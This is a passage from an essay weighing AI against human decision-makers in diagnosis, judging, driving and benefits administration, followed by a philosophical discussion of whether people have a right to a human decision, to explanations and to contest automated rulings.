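*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the last checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the same model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the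 diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The test is a simulation in which the system or physician starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model has the patient's full file and reveals findings only on request, inventing a plausible result if the file lacks one. A third model grades the final diagnosis. The 304 hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published them for teaching.

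MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but on the emergency cases it was 1.7 times as accurate. The system scored about the same on both sets, so its lead shrank almost entirely because physicians did better on cases closer to their usual work.

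Biased marking cannot explain a gap of dozens of percentage points. The marker was a language model, and in the 2025 version it was the same model that powered the best diagnostic system. But when Nori and colleagues had physicians re-mark 112 diagnoses, half from the machine and half from people, the physicians disagreed with the marker on five, and in four of those the marker had been too strict. Memorisation of published cases is also an unlikely explanation, because the 2025 version did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

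The lack of healthy patients is a more serious weakness. Every patient in the teaching cases has something wrong, usually something unusual, so Nori and colleagues could not use these cases to measure false positives. Family doctors see many people whose headaches have no underlying illness behind them, and the 83% score does not measure how many of these people the system would send for needless tests.

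Testing on real patients' charts avoids part of this problem. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from April 2026, which tested an OpenAI model on emergency cases from a Boston hospital at three moments between arrival and admission. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). M3 Global Research, a market research company, puts the number of patients at 76. If both scores refer to all 76, the gap is about nine patients. A 95% confidence interval that treats the scores as separate samples runs from roughly 4 points in the physicians' favour to 27 points in the model's.

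You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that the human score came from only two physicians, neither of whom worked in emergency medicine, and that naming likely diagnoses is not really what emergency doctors do. These are fair criticisms of the headlines. An emergency doctor's first task is to find out whether the patient has something that could soon kill them, and missing a heart attack is much worse than failing to name a rash.

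Neither study shows that patients would be healthier if a machine diagnosed them alone. Microsoft plans a study in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, though EconoTimes gives no start date. Large trials with real patients, such as the Swedish mammography trial, tend to test machines working with doctors.

### Judges and the question of sympathy

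It is less clear what counts as an error for a judge than for a doctor, since people agree that a patient either has a disease or does not. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like the model, and Posner and Saran could not get the model to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

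The researchers then tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger injured in a car accident, where the court had to choose which state's law applied. They varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* A rule might require the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require it to decide which state has the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

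Posner does not conclude that the machine is the better judge. In a lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A *Washington Post* column on the first experiment, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested the judges had shown either fallibility or "superior wisdom".

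Whether a judge errs by acting on sympathy depends on the law. If the law lets a judge consider a defendant's circumstances, as it often does in sentencing, considering them is part of applying it correctly. But in the war crimes appeal, sympathy was legally irrelevant. A judge who claimed to be applying precedent but was moved by sympathy made an error by their own stated standard.

The decision could still be defended as just, because rules are crude and the people who write them cannot foresee every case. But for that defence to work, the judge should be able to state the reason openly and apply it to the next defendant in the same position. Otherwise the outcome depends on which judge hears the case and how likeable the defendant seems, and that variation is noise. We can't tell from the experiments whether the judges' sympathy would pass this test, but they do show that some departures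 from the rules came from factual mistakes rather than mercy.

An auditor comparing judges with a machine should count deliberate departures from the rule separately. Suppose judges depart from the rule in 12 of 100 cases, misreading the facts or the law in 5 and knowingly bending the rule in 7. Their error rate is 5% if bending the rule can be morally justified and 12% if it cannot, so a machine that errs in 8 of the cases does worse than the judges on the first view and better on the second.

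### Driverless cars

The evidence is much better for driving, because machines have replaced people on real roads and crashes are recorded. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. In a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles of these trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

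The researchers worked for Waymo, which must report even minor collisions to a federal regulator. Many human drivers never report theirs, so the human rate for minor crashes is partly an estimate. Serious injuries seldom go unreported, so this problem affects the 85% figure less. Waymo's cars may also have an advantage because they are new and well equipped, while the average American car is over ten years old. To account for this, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven cars. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

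Neither comparison is large enough to show whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so one would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving. By the rule of dividing 3 by the sample size, even a fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than this. It could need more on city streets, where speeds are lower and deaths per mile may be rarer.

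The human average also includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver is harder to beat, and is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive home carefully. For a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, the average is closer to the driving they would replace.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The result of any of these comparisons can depend on which people the machine is compared with. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, criticise the 2025 version of the MAI-DxO study because its physicians were generalists who could not search the web or consult colleagues. The 2026 version partly addresses this by letting physicians use references, which raised their score on the hard cases by 14 points and closed less than a quarter of the gap. Access to colleagues and specialists might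 close more of it, since a general physician who suspects a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist. But comparing a machine with a team of specialists would be unfair in a town where the alternative is a three-month wait.

Time limits can change whether machines or people do better. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but a benefits office still needs to test a machine and its staff with the time each would have in practice.

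The choice of test cases matters just as much. If people struggle mainly with rare diseases, a test made up of hard cases exaggerates the machine's advantage, and one made up of easy cases can hide it. The test cases may also have been in the model's training data. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence that coding models given a bug report could find the faulty files far more often in the software projects used for a popular test than in other projects, which suggests memorisation. A company that tests its own system also has a reason to choose cases the system handles well.

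Studies are published slowly, so their results understate how well current models perform. The emergency study tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. By the time the results appeared in April 2026, that model was long out of date.

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system, with the same inputs and threshold, the average error rate is still 20%, but one good applicant in five is rejected by all ten. Human employers also share prejudices, so the real difference is smaller, but applying elsewhere does not help much when the same software assesses every application.

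Averages also hide machines' weakness in rare situations. Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula that week. But letting people overrule a formula helps less than this example suggests, because they tend to see exceptions too often. Some exceptions are real, though, and a machine can meet one in many places at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and that so many did so at once that a backlog formed.

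## Does a lower error rate settle who should decide?

Suppose a fair comparison shows that an office's automated system wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and its staff wrongly refuse 8%. If the staff keep making the decisions, 300 more people in every 10,000 with valid claims lose money they were entitled to. Many claimants would still want a person to decide, and legal scholars disagree about whether they have a right to a human decision.

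Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the main case against such a right the Better Decision Argument. She rejects it, but in outline it runs:

1. People have a claim to good decisions, meaning decisions that are accurate, fair and respectful.
2. Their reasons for wanting a human to decide are really reasons for wanting a decision with those qualities.
3. In some kinds of case, a machine's decisions will have more of those qualities than a person's.
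4. In those cases people have no claim to a human decision, and insisting on one may be wrong, because somebody will suffer the extra errors.

Flint, Michigan, is an example of step 4. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers are keenest to require a human where the stakes are highest, since automation has done well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Her objection is reasonable, because high stakes make human errors worse too.

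The evidence for step 3 is strong for some tasks and thin for others. Most of the philosophical dispute is about step 2.

### Huq's four grounds

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the fullest defence of step 2 in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which considers decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare. Since every machine decision already contains some human judgement, a right to a human decision must mean that a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified someone. Huq tests four possible grounds for this right and finds that none supports it.

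Huq holds that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that either could do. Accuracy would be the simplest reason to leave a decision to a person, but if Huq is right, it would tend to favour the machine. A single error also does not prove that the state has wronged someone. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, and so accept that they will convict some innocent people.

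Huq takes errors more seriously when they fall mainly on one race or sex, but no decision-maker, human or automated, can equalise every measure of error. If fraud is rarer in one group of claimants than in another, a system with the same error rates for both has lower precision in the first group, meaning that a smaller share of the people it flags there have committed fraud. This happens even though honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged.

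People may also have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even if doing so does not change the outcome. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker serves this interest better. Defendants can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. A welfare claimant may feel humiliated when a stranger, who may dislike them, goes through their failings. Some people hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it. Huq suspects that the remaining wish for human contact is little more than an aesthetic preference that our children may not share, but this guess about the future does not settle what people are owed now.

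A better reason to take part is to correct a mistake. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look. Huq finds the case troubling but has several objections to basing a general right on it:

- Reviewers add errors as well as removing them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines, and the differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.
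- People whom the machine rightly refused will appeal too. Wealth and education may predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do.
- Many legal rules allow only a fixed list of facts, so new reasons cannot change the result.
- If a system lacks a relevant fact, adding it helps everyone, while a review helps only the person who asked for it.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on who appeals. Suppose 100 wrongly refused people appeal, along with 300 rightly refused ones, and the reviewer decides 80% of each group's cases correctly. The review corrects 80 wrong refusals and creates 60 wrong grants, so there are 20 fewer errors. If 500 rightly refused people appeal, it creates 100 wrong grants and there are 20 more errors. In general, if *W* wrongly refused and *R* rightly refused people appeal, and the reviewer is right with probability *r*, review reduces the number of errors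 only if

*r* × *W* > (1 − *r*) × *R*.

But if a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong grant, the review with 500 undeserving appellants still prevents 240 units of harm and causes only 100. For bail, a wrong reversal may do more harm than a wrong detention, since the person released may go on to commit a violent crime. So Huq's objection is a good reason to work out the harm from each kind of error for each type of decision, but not to reject review in general.

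His other objections are weaker in Taylor's case. Even a rule with a fixed list of facts gives the wrong answer if the office has recorded one of those facts incorrectly. The office can also both repair the system and hear her appeal, and hearing the appeal is one way to discover that the system needs repair.

Huq's third ground concerns the quality of the state's reasoning. Citizens might insist that the state act for reasons, but it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A machine's designers do supply reasons, but in advance. Citizens might also object to being treated as a statistic. Huq replies that seatbelt laws rest on population-wide evidence too, and that even good human judgement depends on generalisations.

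He concedes more about blame for past acts, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. One person sees that the screen is blue, and another believes it is blue because of the odds. If the screen had been red, the first person would have noticed, but the second would still have believed it was blue. Punishing people on the odds alone does not deter them, because behaving well does not protect them from punishment.

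Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. This seems too hasty, since an honest claimant fined for resembling a fraudster has an obvious complaint. But an official could fine her on the same evidence, so her complaint is about the evidence, not the use of a machine.

The last ground is the effect on society. Machine decisions are cheap, so a state may use its powers more freely, which is especially worrying with armed drones. Governments and companies with a lot of data may gain power over everyone else. Officials may trust machines too much, and the law may develop more slowly if people no longer apply it to new cases. Huq accepts that such concerns can justify keeping people in particular roles. But he doubts that individuals, each claiming a right in their own case, could restrain a powerful state, and he prefers audits and direct limits on power.

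Huq bases the limits on machine decisions on what machines can do. In his view, the state should not use them where it lacks data, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. Elsewhere, he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" to describe a system that has sound training data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, which requires, for example, that events the system gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

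The law professor Cary Coglianese endorses this analysis in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He argues that if machines do better in the ways that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse human decision. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions instead. To show that people can like automation, he cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence, because frequent customers would have more disputes and be more likely to return anyway. If some people prefer machines and others prefer humans, an office could offer both.

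### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

A choice between the two is only one version of the right. *The right to human decision*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes three:

- a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer
- a right to opt out and have a person decide instead
- a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

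The better-decision argument is strongest against excluding the machine. In the example at the start of this section, exclusion gives everyone the staff's 8% error rate, including claimants who would prefer the machine's 5%. Someone who opts out accepts the higher risk mainly for herself, though she may lengthen the queue for others. A dangerous defendant who expects a bad score would also have good reason to opt out and choose a judge. A right to contest leaves the machine's decisions in place unless someone challenges them, so its drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and the mistakes they make.

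An argument for one of these rights need not support the others. Taylor needed someone to correct a false record, which is a reason to let people contest background checks but not to ban the checks. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a strong preference for a human to make or at least review important decisions about oneself, which some people connect with dignity. That preference could justify an opt-out for the people who hold it, but hardly a ban that binds everyone else. The worry that drones make killing too easy does support a ban, and an opt-out would be useless there because the targets of drone strikes aren't given a choice.

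Lawmakers can combine a right to opt out of automated decisions with a right to contest them. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, EU data protection law lets people opt out, with exceptions, and in some of the excepted cases they must instead be able to contest the decision with human help.

A right to contest can also rule out automating a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need more than an explanation to challenge a decision. They need to see the data the system used about them, try alternative inputs, add missing information, and learn whether equally accurate models would have decided differently. The paper questions whether an office should automate decisions that it cannot give people enough support to contest.

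### Better for whom, and by what standard?

Step 3 of the argument depends on a standard for comparing decisions. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) assesses the Durham police's risk tool against four standards: accuracy, fairness and equality before the law, transparency and accountability, and privacy and freedom of expression. A tool that is more accurate than officers but less transparent is better overall only if the extra accuracy outweighs the lost transparency, and error rates cannot determine whether it does.

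Even if accuracy is all that matters, a system with a lower average error rate can make more errors for some people. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims from every group of claimants. A machine wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims from most people, but 30% from the one claimant in ten who has worked abroad. Its average is 6.6%, so it wrongly refuses 140 fewer people than staff do in every 10,000 with valid claims. But among the 1,000 of them who have worked abroad, the number of wrong refusals rises from 80 to 300.

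Huq proposes improving the machine when its errors are unequal, because human errors can be just as unequal. Until then, the office can send claims from people who have worked abroad to its staff. The total would then be 360 + 80 = 440 wrong refusals, compared with 660 for the machine alone and 800 for the staff alone. The better-decision argument therefore supports using a human for some claims, if it is applied to each kind of claim instead of the average. But this only helps groups that the office has thought to check, so a claimant with a rare combination of circumstances may be badly served without anyone noticing.

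### When nobody is sure what is right

Cox objects that a self-driving car might predict exactly whom it would hit and how badly, while its makers remained unsure whether it should swerve to kill one person instead of five. She calls this uncertainty about what one ought to do "normative uncertainty" and uses it against both sides of the debate.

Defenders of human decisions often argue that people can explain their decisions and modern machines cannot. They want an explanation to give the reasons that actually produced the decision. Cox imagines a judge torn equally between two theories of how to judge, one of which clearly favours the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The judge could rationally toss a coin, but he could not rationally admit it in his opinion, since both theories condemn deciding the case that way. He would publish the winning theory's reasons, although the coin decided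 the case. Cox concludes that a machine's failure to give its real reasons is not a reason to prefer human judges.

This is a good point about hard cases, but in a routine case, a clerk who refuses a claim because a payslip is missing can truthfully give that as the reason. Cox replies that even in an easy case, an opinion does not show whether the judge follows the right theory or a bad one that happens to give the same result. That is true, but the claimant mainly needs to know which payslip to send.

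Cox responds to the better-decision argument by pointing out that someone has to define "better" for the machine. Designers who are unsure may pick the theory they find most plausible, which can be irrational even if that theory is probably correct. Suppose they are 51% confident in a theory that allows either side to win a case and 49% confident in one that allows only the plaintiff to win. A ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories. A machine that follows only the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, running a 49% risk of error for no benefit.

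Picking the most likely theory also ignores the stakes. Suppose the designers are 90% confident in a theory on which the defendant should win but a ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. They give 10% to a theory on which a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If a minor mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a huge one as 100, a ruling for the defendant has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and a ruling for the plaintiff has 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The machine should therefore rule for the plaintiff, even though its designers think the theory favoring the defendant is probably right. Cox warns that rival theories may have no common scale of harm, in which case this calculation is impossible, and philosophers have no agreed alternative.

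Her argument also gives new support to Huq's exception for moral judgements. In 2020 he could say that machines could not make them. Language models can now write plausible moral arguments and legal opinions, so the exception needs a basis other than the limits of machines.

A defender of machines can reply that human institutions also just pick a theory of justice, as an office does when it gives its clerks a written rule. Cox shows how a rational judge could take uncertainty into account, but not that real judges do this well. Designers can also build a system that treats its own goal as uncertain and asks people when it is unsure, an approach Cox welcomes. And for many decisions, such as whether a claimant has turned 67, the standard is not in doubt and applying it takes no theory of justice.

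Cox would therefore ask how many cases to settle at once. A conventional machine applies one choice to all of them, while a person can decide case by case. Self-driving cars need general rules because there is no time to deliberate in an emergency, and human drivers also follow rules, such as not swerving for squirrels. Courts exist partly to work through hard cases, so case-by-case decisions may suit them better. A benefits office can settle the age rule once for everybody, but if claimants lose money for missing an appointment without good cause, it may do better to judge "good cause" case by case, because the next claimant may have a reason nobody anticipated.

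## What is a person owed besides a correct decision?

Suppose a benefits office uses an automated system that never makes a mistake. A claimant it refuses has no right to the money, so she cannot complain of an error. Several philosophers think she may still have a complaint, for example that nobody considered her case, that the office gave her no reasons, or that she had no chance to respond. Only a human decision-maker could address some of these complaints. A better system could address others, which many human officials also fail to address.

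### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people in certain roles, such as doctors and judges, owe the people they decide about more than the right answer. In outline:

1. People deserve recognition respect, which is the respect due to anyone simply for being a human moral agent.
2. If a decision could change someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. This means endorsing the decision for that particular person, with an understanding of what it will do to her life.
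3. A machine cannot bear moral weight, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to a machine denies the person recognition respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

The argument allows people to use a machine's recommendation if they still bear the weight of the decision themselves. A doctor does this by considering the computer's recommendation, agreeing with it and taking responsibility for it, but not by just telling a patient that the computer has ruled out surgery. Susienka doubts that this would work well in practice, because officials face pressure to accept what a system recommends. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

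Many human decisions fail to meet the standard in Premise 2. An official who decides 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. A claimant's case may get more careful treatment from a system that reads every document she sent and answers each point in her letter. Susienka could reply that the official is failing in a duty, which is a reason to hire more officials. But if the office never hires them, the claimant gets neither recognition nor the system's lower error rate. The argument is therefore most convincing for decisions that institutions already make with some care, such as a prison sentence or the withdrawal of life support, and weakest for routine decisions that officials make in bulk.

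If the machine is more accurate, keeping human judges for the sake of recognition would mean convicting more innocent people. Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall and asks only that we admit what we lose by using it.

She also thinks that people lose something when they hand over decisions. A judge who has to send someone to prison for twenty years over a minor offence must consider whether the law is too harsh. If a machine passes the sentence, perhaps nobody will. This is a good reason to keep some people involved in applying harsh laws, though it does not show that they must decide every case.

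A patient who learns that an operation kills one in three people with her condition has learned something important about her own prospects, so the claim that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability is a weaker part of the argument. The patient could more reasonably complain if the system ignored facts that set her apart from other people with her condition.

### Judges who share our condition

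A judge can feel responsible for a sentence without being at risk of receiving one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that this risk matters too, because in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgement under the same process. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial for theft, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine faces no such risk, so its verdicts lack this quality, though Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once the legal system also has robot defendants.

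*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For example, if role reversal is meant to stop judges from being cruel to people unlike themselves, a machine with no tendency to cruelty may not need it. But *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

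Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes mercy as treating someone more leniently than they deserve out of charitable concern, perhaps because they have repented or suffered an abusive childhood. He thinks mercy is based on reasons, and he accepts that a programmed judge might give suitably merciful sentences. But those sentences would not express one human being's sympathy for another, because the machine does not share the human condition. He calls the value of this shared condition "solidarity".

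Tasioulas makes a related argument about punishment. We hold adults, but not small children, responsible for their crimes, so punishing an adult is a way of respecting them. He suggests that full respect may also require that whoever passes sentence be capable of taking responsibility for it. A machine's designers are responsible for how it works, but they are less directly responsible for a particular sentence than a judge would be.

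These are real losses, but a prisoner whom a machine releases two years early still gains two years of freedom. Humans also show mercy unevenly. In the war crimes experiment by Posner and Saran, judges favoured sympathetic defendants even though sympathy was legally irrelevant. Tasioulas himself cites American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

Asylum is also a difficult case for role reversal, since a judge who is a citizen does not risk deportation. A defender could say that the judge might have been born in the applicant's country. But that defense relies on the judge's ability to imagine being in the applicant's place rather than on any real risk, and the judge who admits 5% of applicants presumably has that ability too.

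### Reasons

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to an explanation.

On her account, a right has to protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. That interest is informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after yourself when dealing with an institution. People who know an institution's rules can plan their lives to meet them, argue for better ones, and challenge mistakes. This matters most when people cannot realistically avoid the institution, as with courts and welfare offices.

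The right to an explanation may be hard to satisfy at a reasonable cost. A simple explanation may leave out what the claimant needs to know, a detailed one may be too technical for her to use, and writing a personal one for everyone could be too expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and provide free expert help for people applying the rules to their own cases.

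Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how useful it can be to know the general rule a system applies. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. The system spreads her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and it calculates that the government overpaid her. Once campaigners had publicised this averaging method, people could show that their debts were wrong without knowing exactly how the system had processed their files.

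Indiana's welfare system shows the need for experts. After the state automated much of it, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate", which could mean that they had forgotten to sign a form. Before the change, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out what was wrong.

Many human decisions also come without reasons, and Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. Her argument therefore doesn't favor an official who gives no reasons over an algorithm whose decisions are explained. If the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would rule out any procedure that leaves people unable to understand how to comply with the rules.

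A machine's explanation of a decision may be accurate and still not justify it. Tasioulas describes a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, an accurate explanation might be "your law firm usually loses", which doesn't justify the decision. An explanation citing patent law would seem to justify it but would be false. Interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, make this problem easier to detect.

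Explanations can matter even when nobody can act on them. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. An automated tenant check reported to the building's manager that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details, and the manager turned him away. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. His mother learned the reason for the refusal too late to act on it.

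Rubel and colleagues argue that she had a claim to know anyway, because making sense of your own life is part of being in charge of it. They compare withholding such information to telling a kind lie, which can wrong someone even if it makes no difference to what that person does. They also think people have a claim to correct false data. Automated checks had confused Catherine Taylor with someone else, and one company that held false records about her had a policy of never changing records when people reported errors.

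Algorithms now affect nearly everything, but the claim to an explanation covers only important parts of life, not music recommendations. Understanding a decision also often takes little information. It may be enough to know that a machine ran the check, what its main limitations are, and which facts counted. Many people will ignore this information, just as many patients ignore the information they get before treatment, but that is not a reason to withhold it.

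### A chance to answer

A person who knows the reasons for a decision may want to dispute them. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines several theories of why people should be able to contest decisions. On some theories, the purpose is to correct errors, so there would be no need to contest the decisions of a machine that made none. Other theories hold that letting people respond respects them as reasoning agents or as members of a community, which is valuable even if the decision was right.

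A hearing can matter even when it doesn't change the decision, as long as a good answer would have changed it. If the result was fixed in advance, the hearing is an empty ritual. But suppose a claimant says she missed an appointment because she was in hospital, and the officer would have restored her payment if the hospital had confirmed it. The officer has taken her account seriously, even if it turns out to be false.

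A language model passes this test if it reads her letter, checks with the hospital and has the authority to restore the payment, because she then has a real chance to answer. A human officer who has no authority to overrule the system doesn't give her that chance. If a hearing is also valuable as a relationship between members of a community, a machine's hearing lacks that value, though an indifferent officer's may lack it too.

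In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it protects individuals, and they tended to want the same processes for contesting AI decisions as for human ones. Lyons and colleagues distinguish contestability from recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. A bank offers recourse if it tells a rejected borrower that she would qualify with £3,000 more income. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she instead needs a way to challenge the decision.

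A right to appeal may also be hard to use. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision about their content. Many had trouble appealing, often because they could not find instructions or never got an answer.

Individual appeals are also a poor way to challenge a rule that applies to everyone. If a benefits office stops payments whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 60%, a claimant can dispute her own score, but her objection may be that 60% is too low. Vredenburgh points to American agencies' existing practice of publishing a proposed rule with the reasons for it and inviting comments. The office could do the same with its threshold and the weight it gives false accusations relative to missed frauds. Claimants would then have a say in the value judgement before the system applied it to them.

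### Rule by algorithms

Citizens also have an interest in how the state makes decisions about other people. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise and limit what people can do. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, he argues, which threatens legitimacy even if the results are good.

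Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The staff know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He fears that governments could become similarly dependent through a series of changes that each seem sensible.

Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a system uses, as well as know what it is for, such as finding likely tax evaders. He thinks an explanation only specialists could understand would not be sufficient. This standard seems too strict, because few citizens can follow the tax code either. They rely on accountants, journalists and opposition politicians to find its faults. Independent experts could do the same for an algorithm, if they can examine it and explain to the public what they find.

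*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* counters that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations. On this view, a secret formula for timing traffic lights may be harmless, but one for stopping benefits may prevent people from using their right to appeal.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power must be able to explain their decisions to the political community as a whole, so that its members can judge whether they are using their power legitimately. This power includes more than deciding individual cases. Discussing Lazar's work in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) notes that systems also help define what a decision is about, for example by representing need as a predicted cost.

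People may need explanations even of systems that do not harm them personally. Rubel and colleagues give the example of the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record. White people had little personal stake in this, but as citizens they had good reason to want to know about it.

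Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. An understaffed tax agency may catch far more evasion with an algorithm, and a well-designed algorithm may be less biased than the officials it replaces. He thinks these benefits have to be weighed against the loss of participation and understanding, and he is pessimistic about getting the benefits without the loss.

### What people find fair

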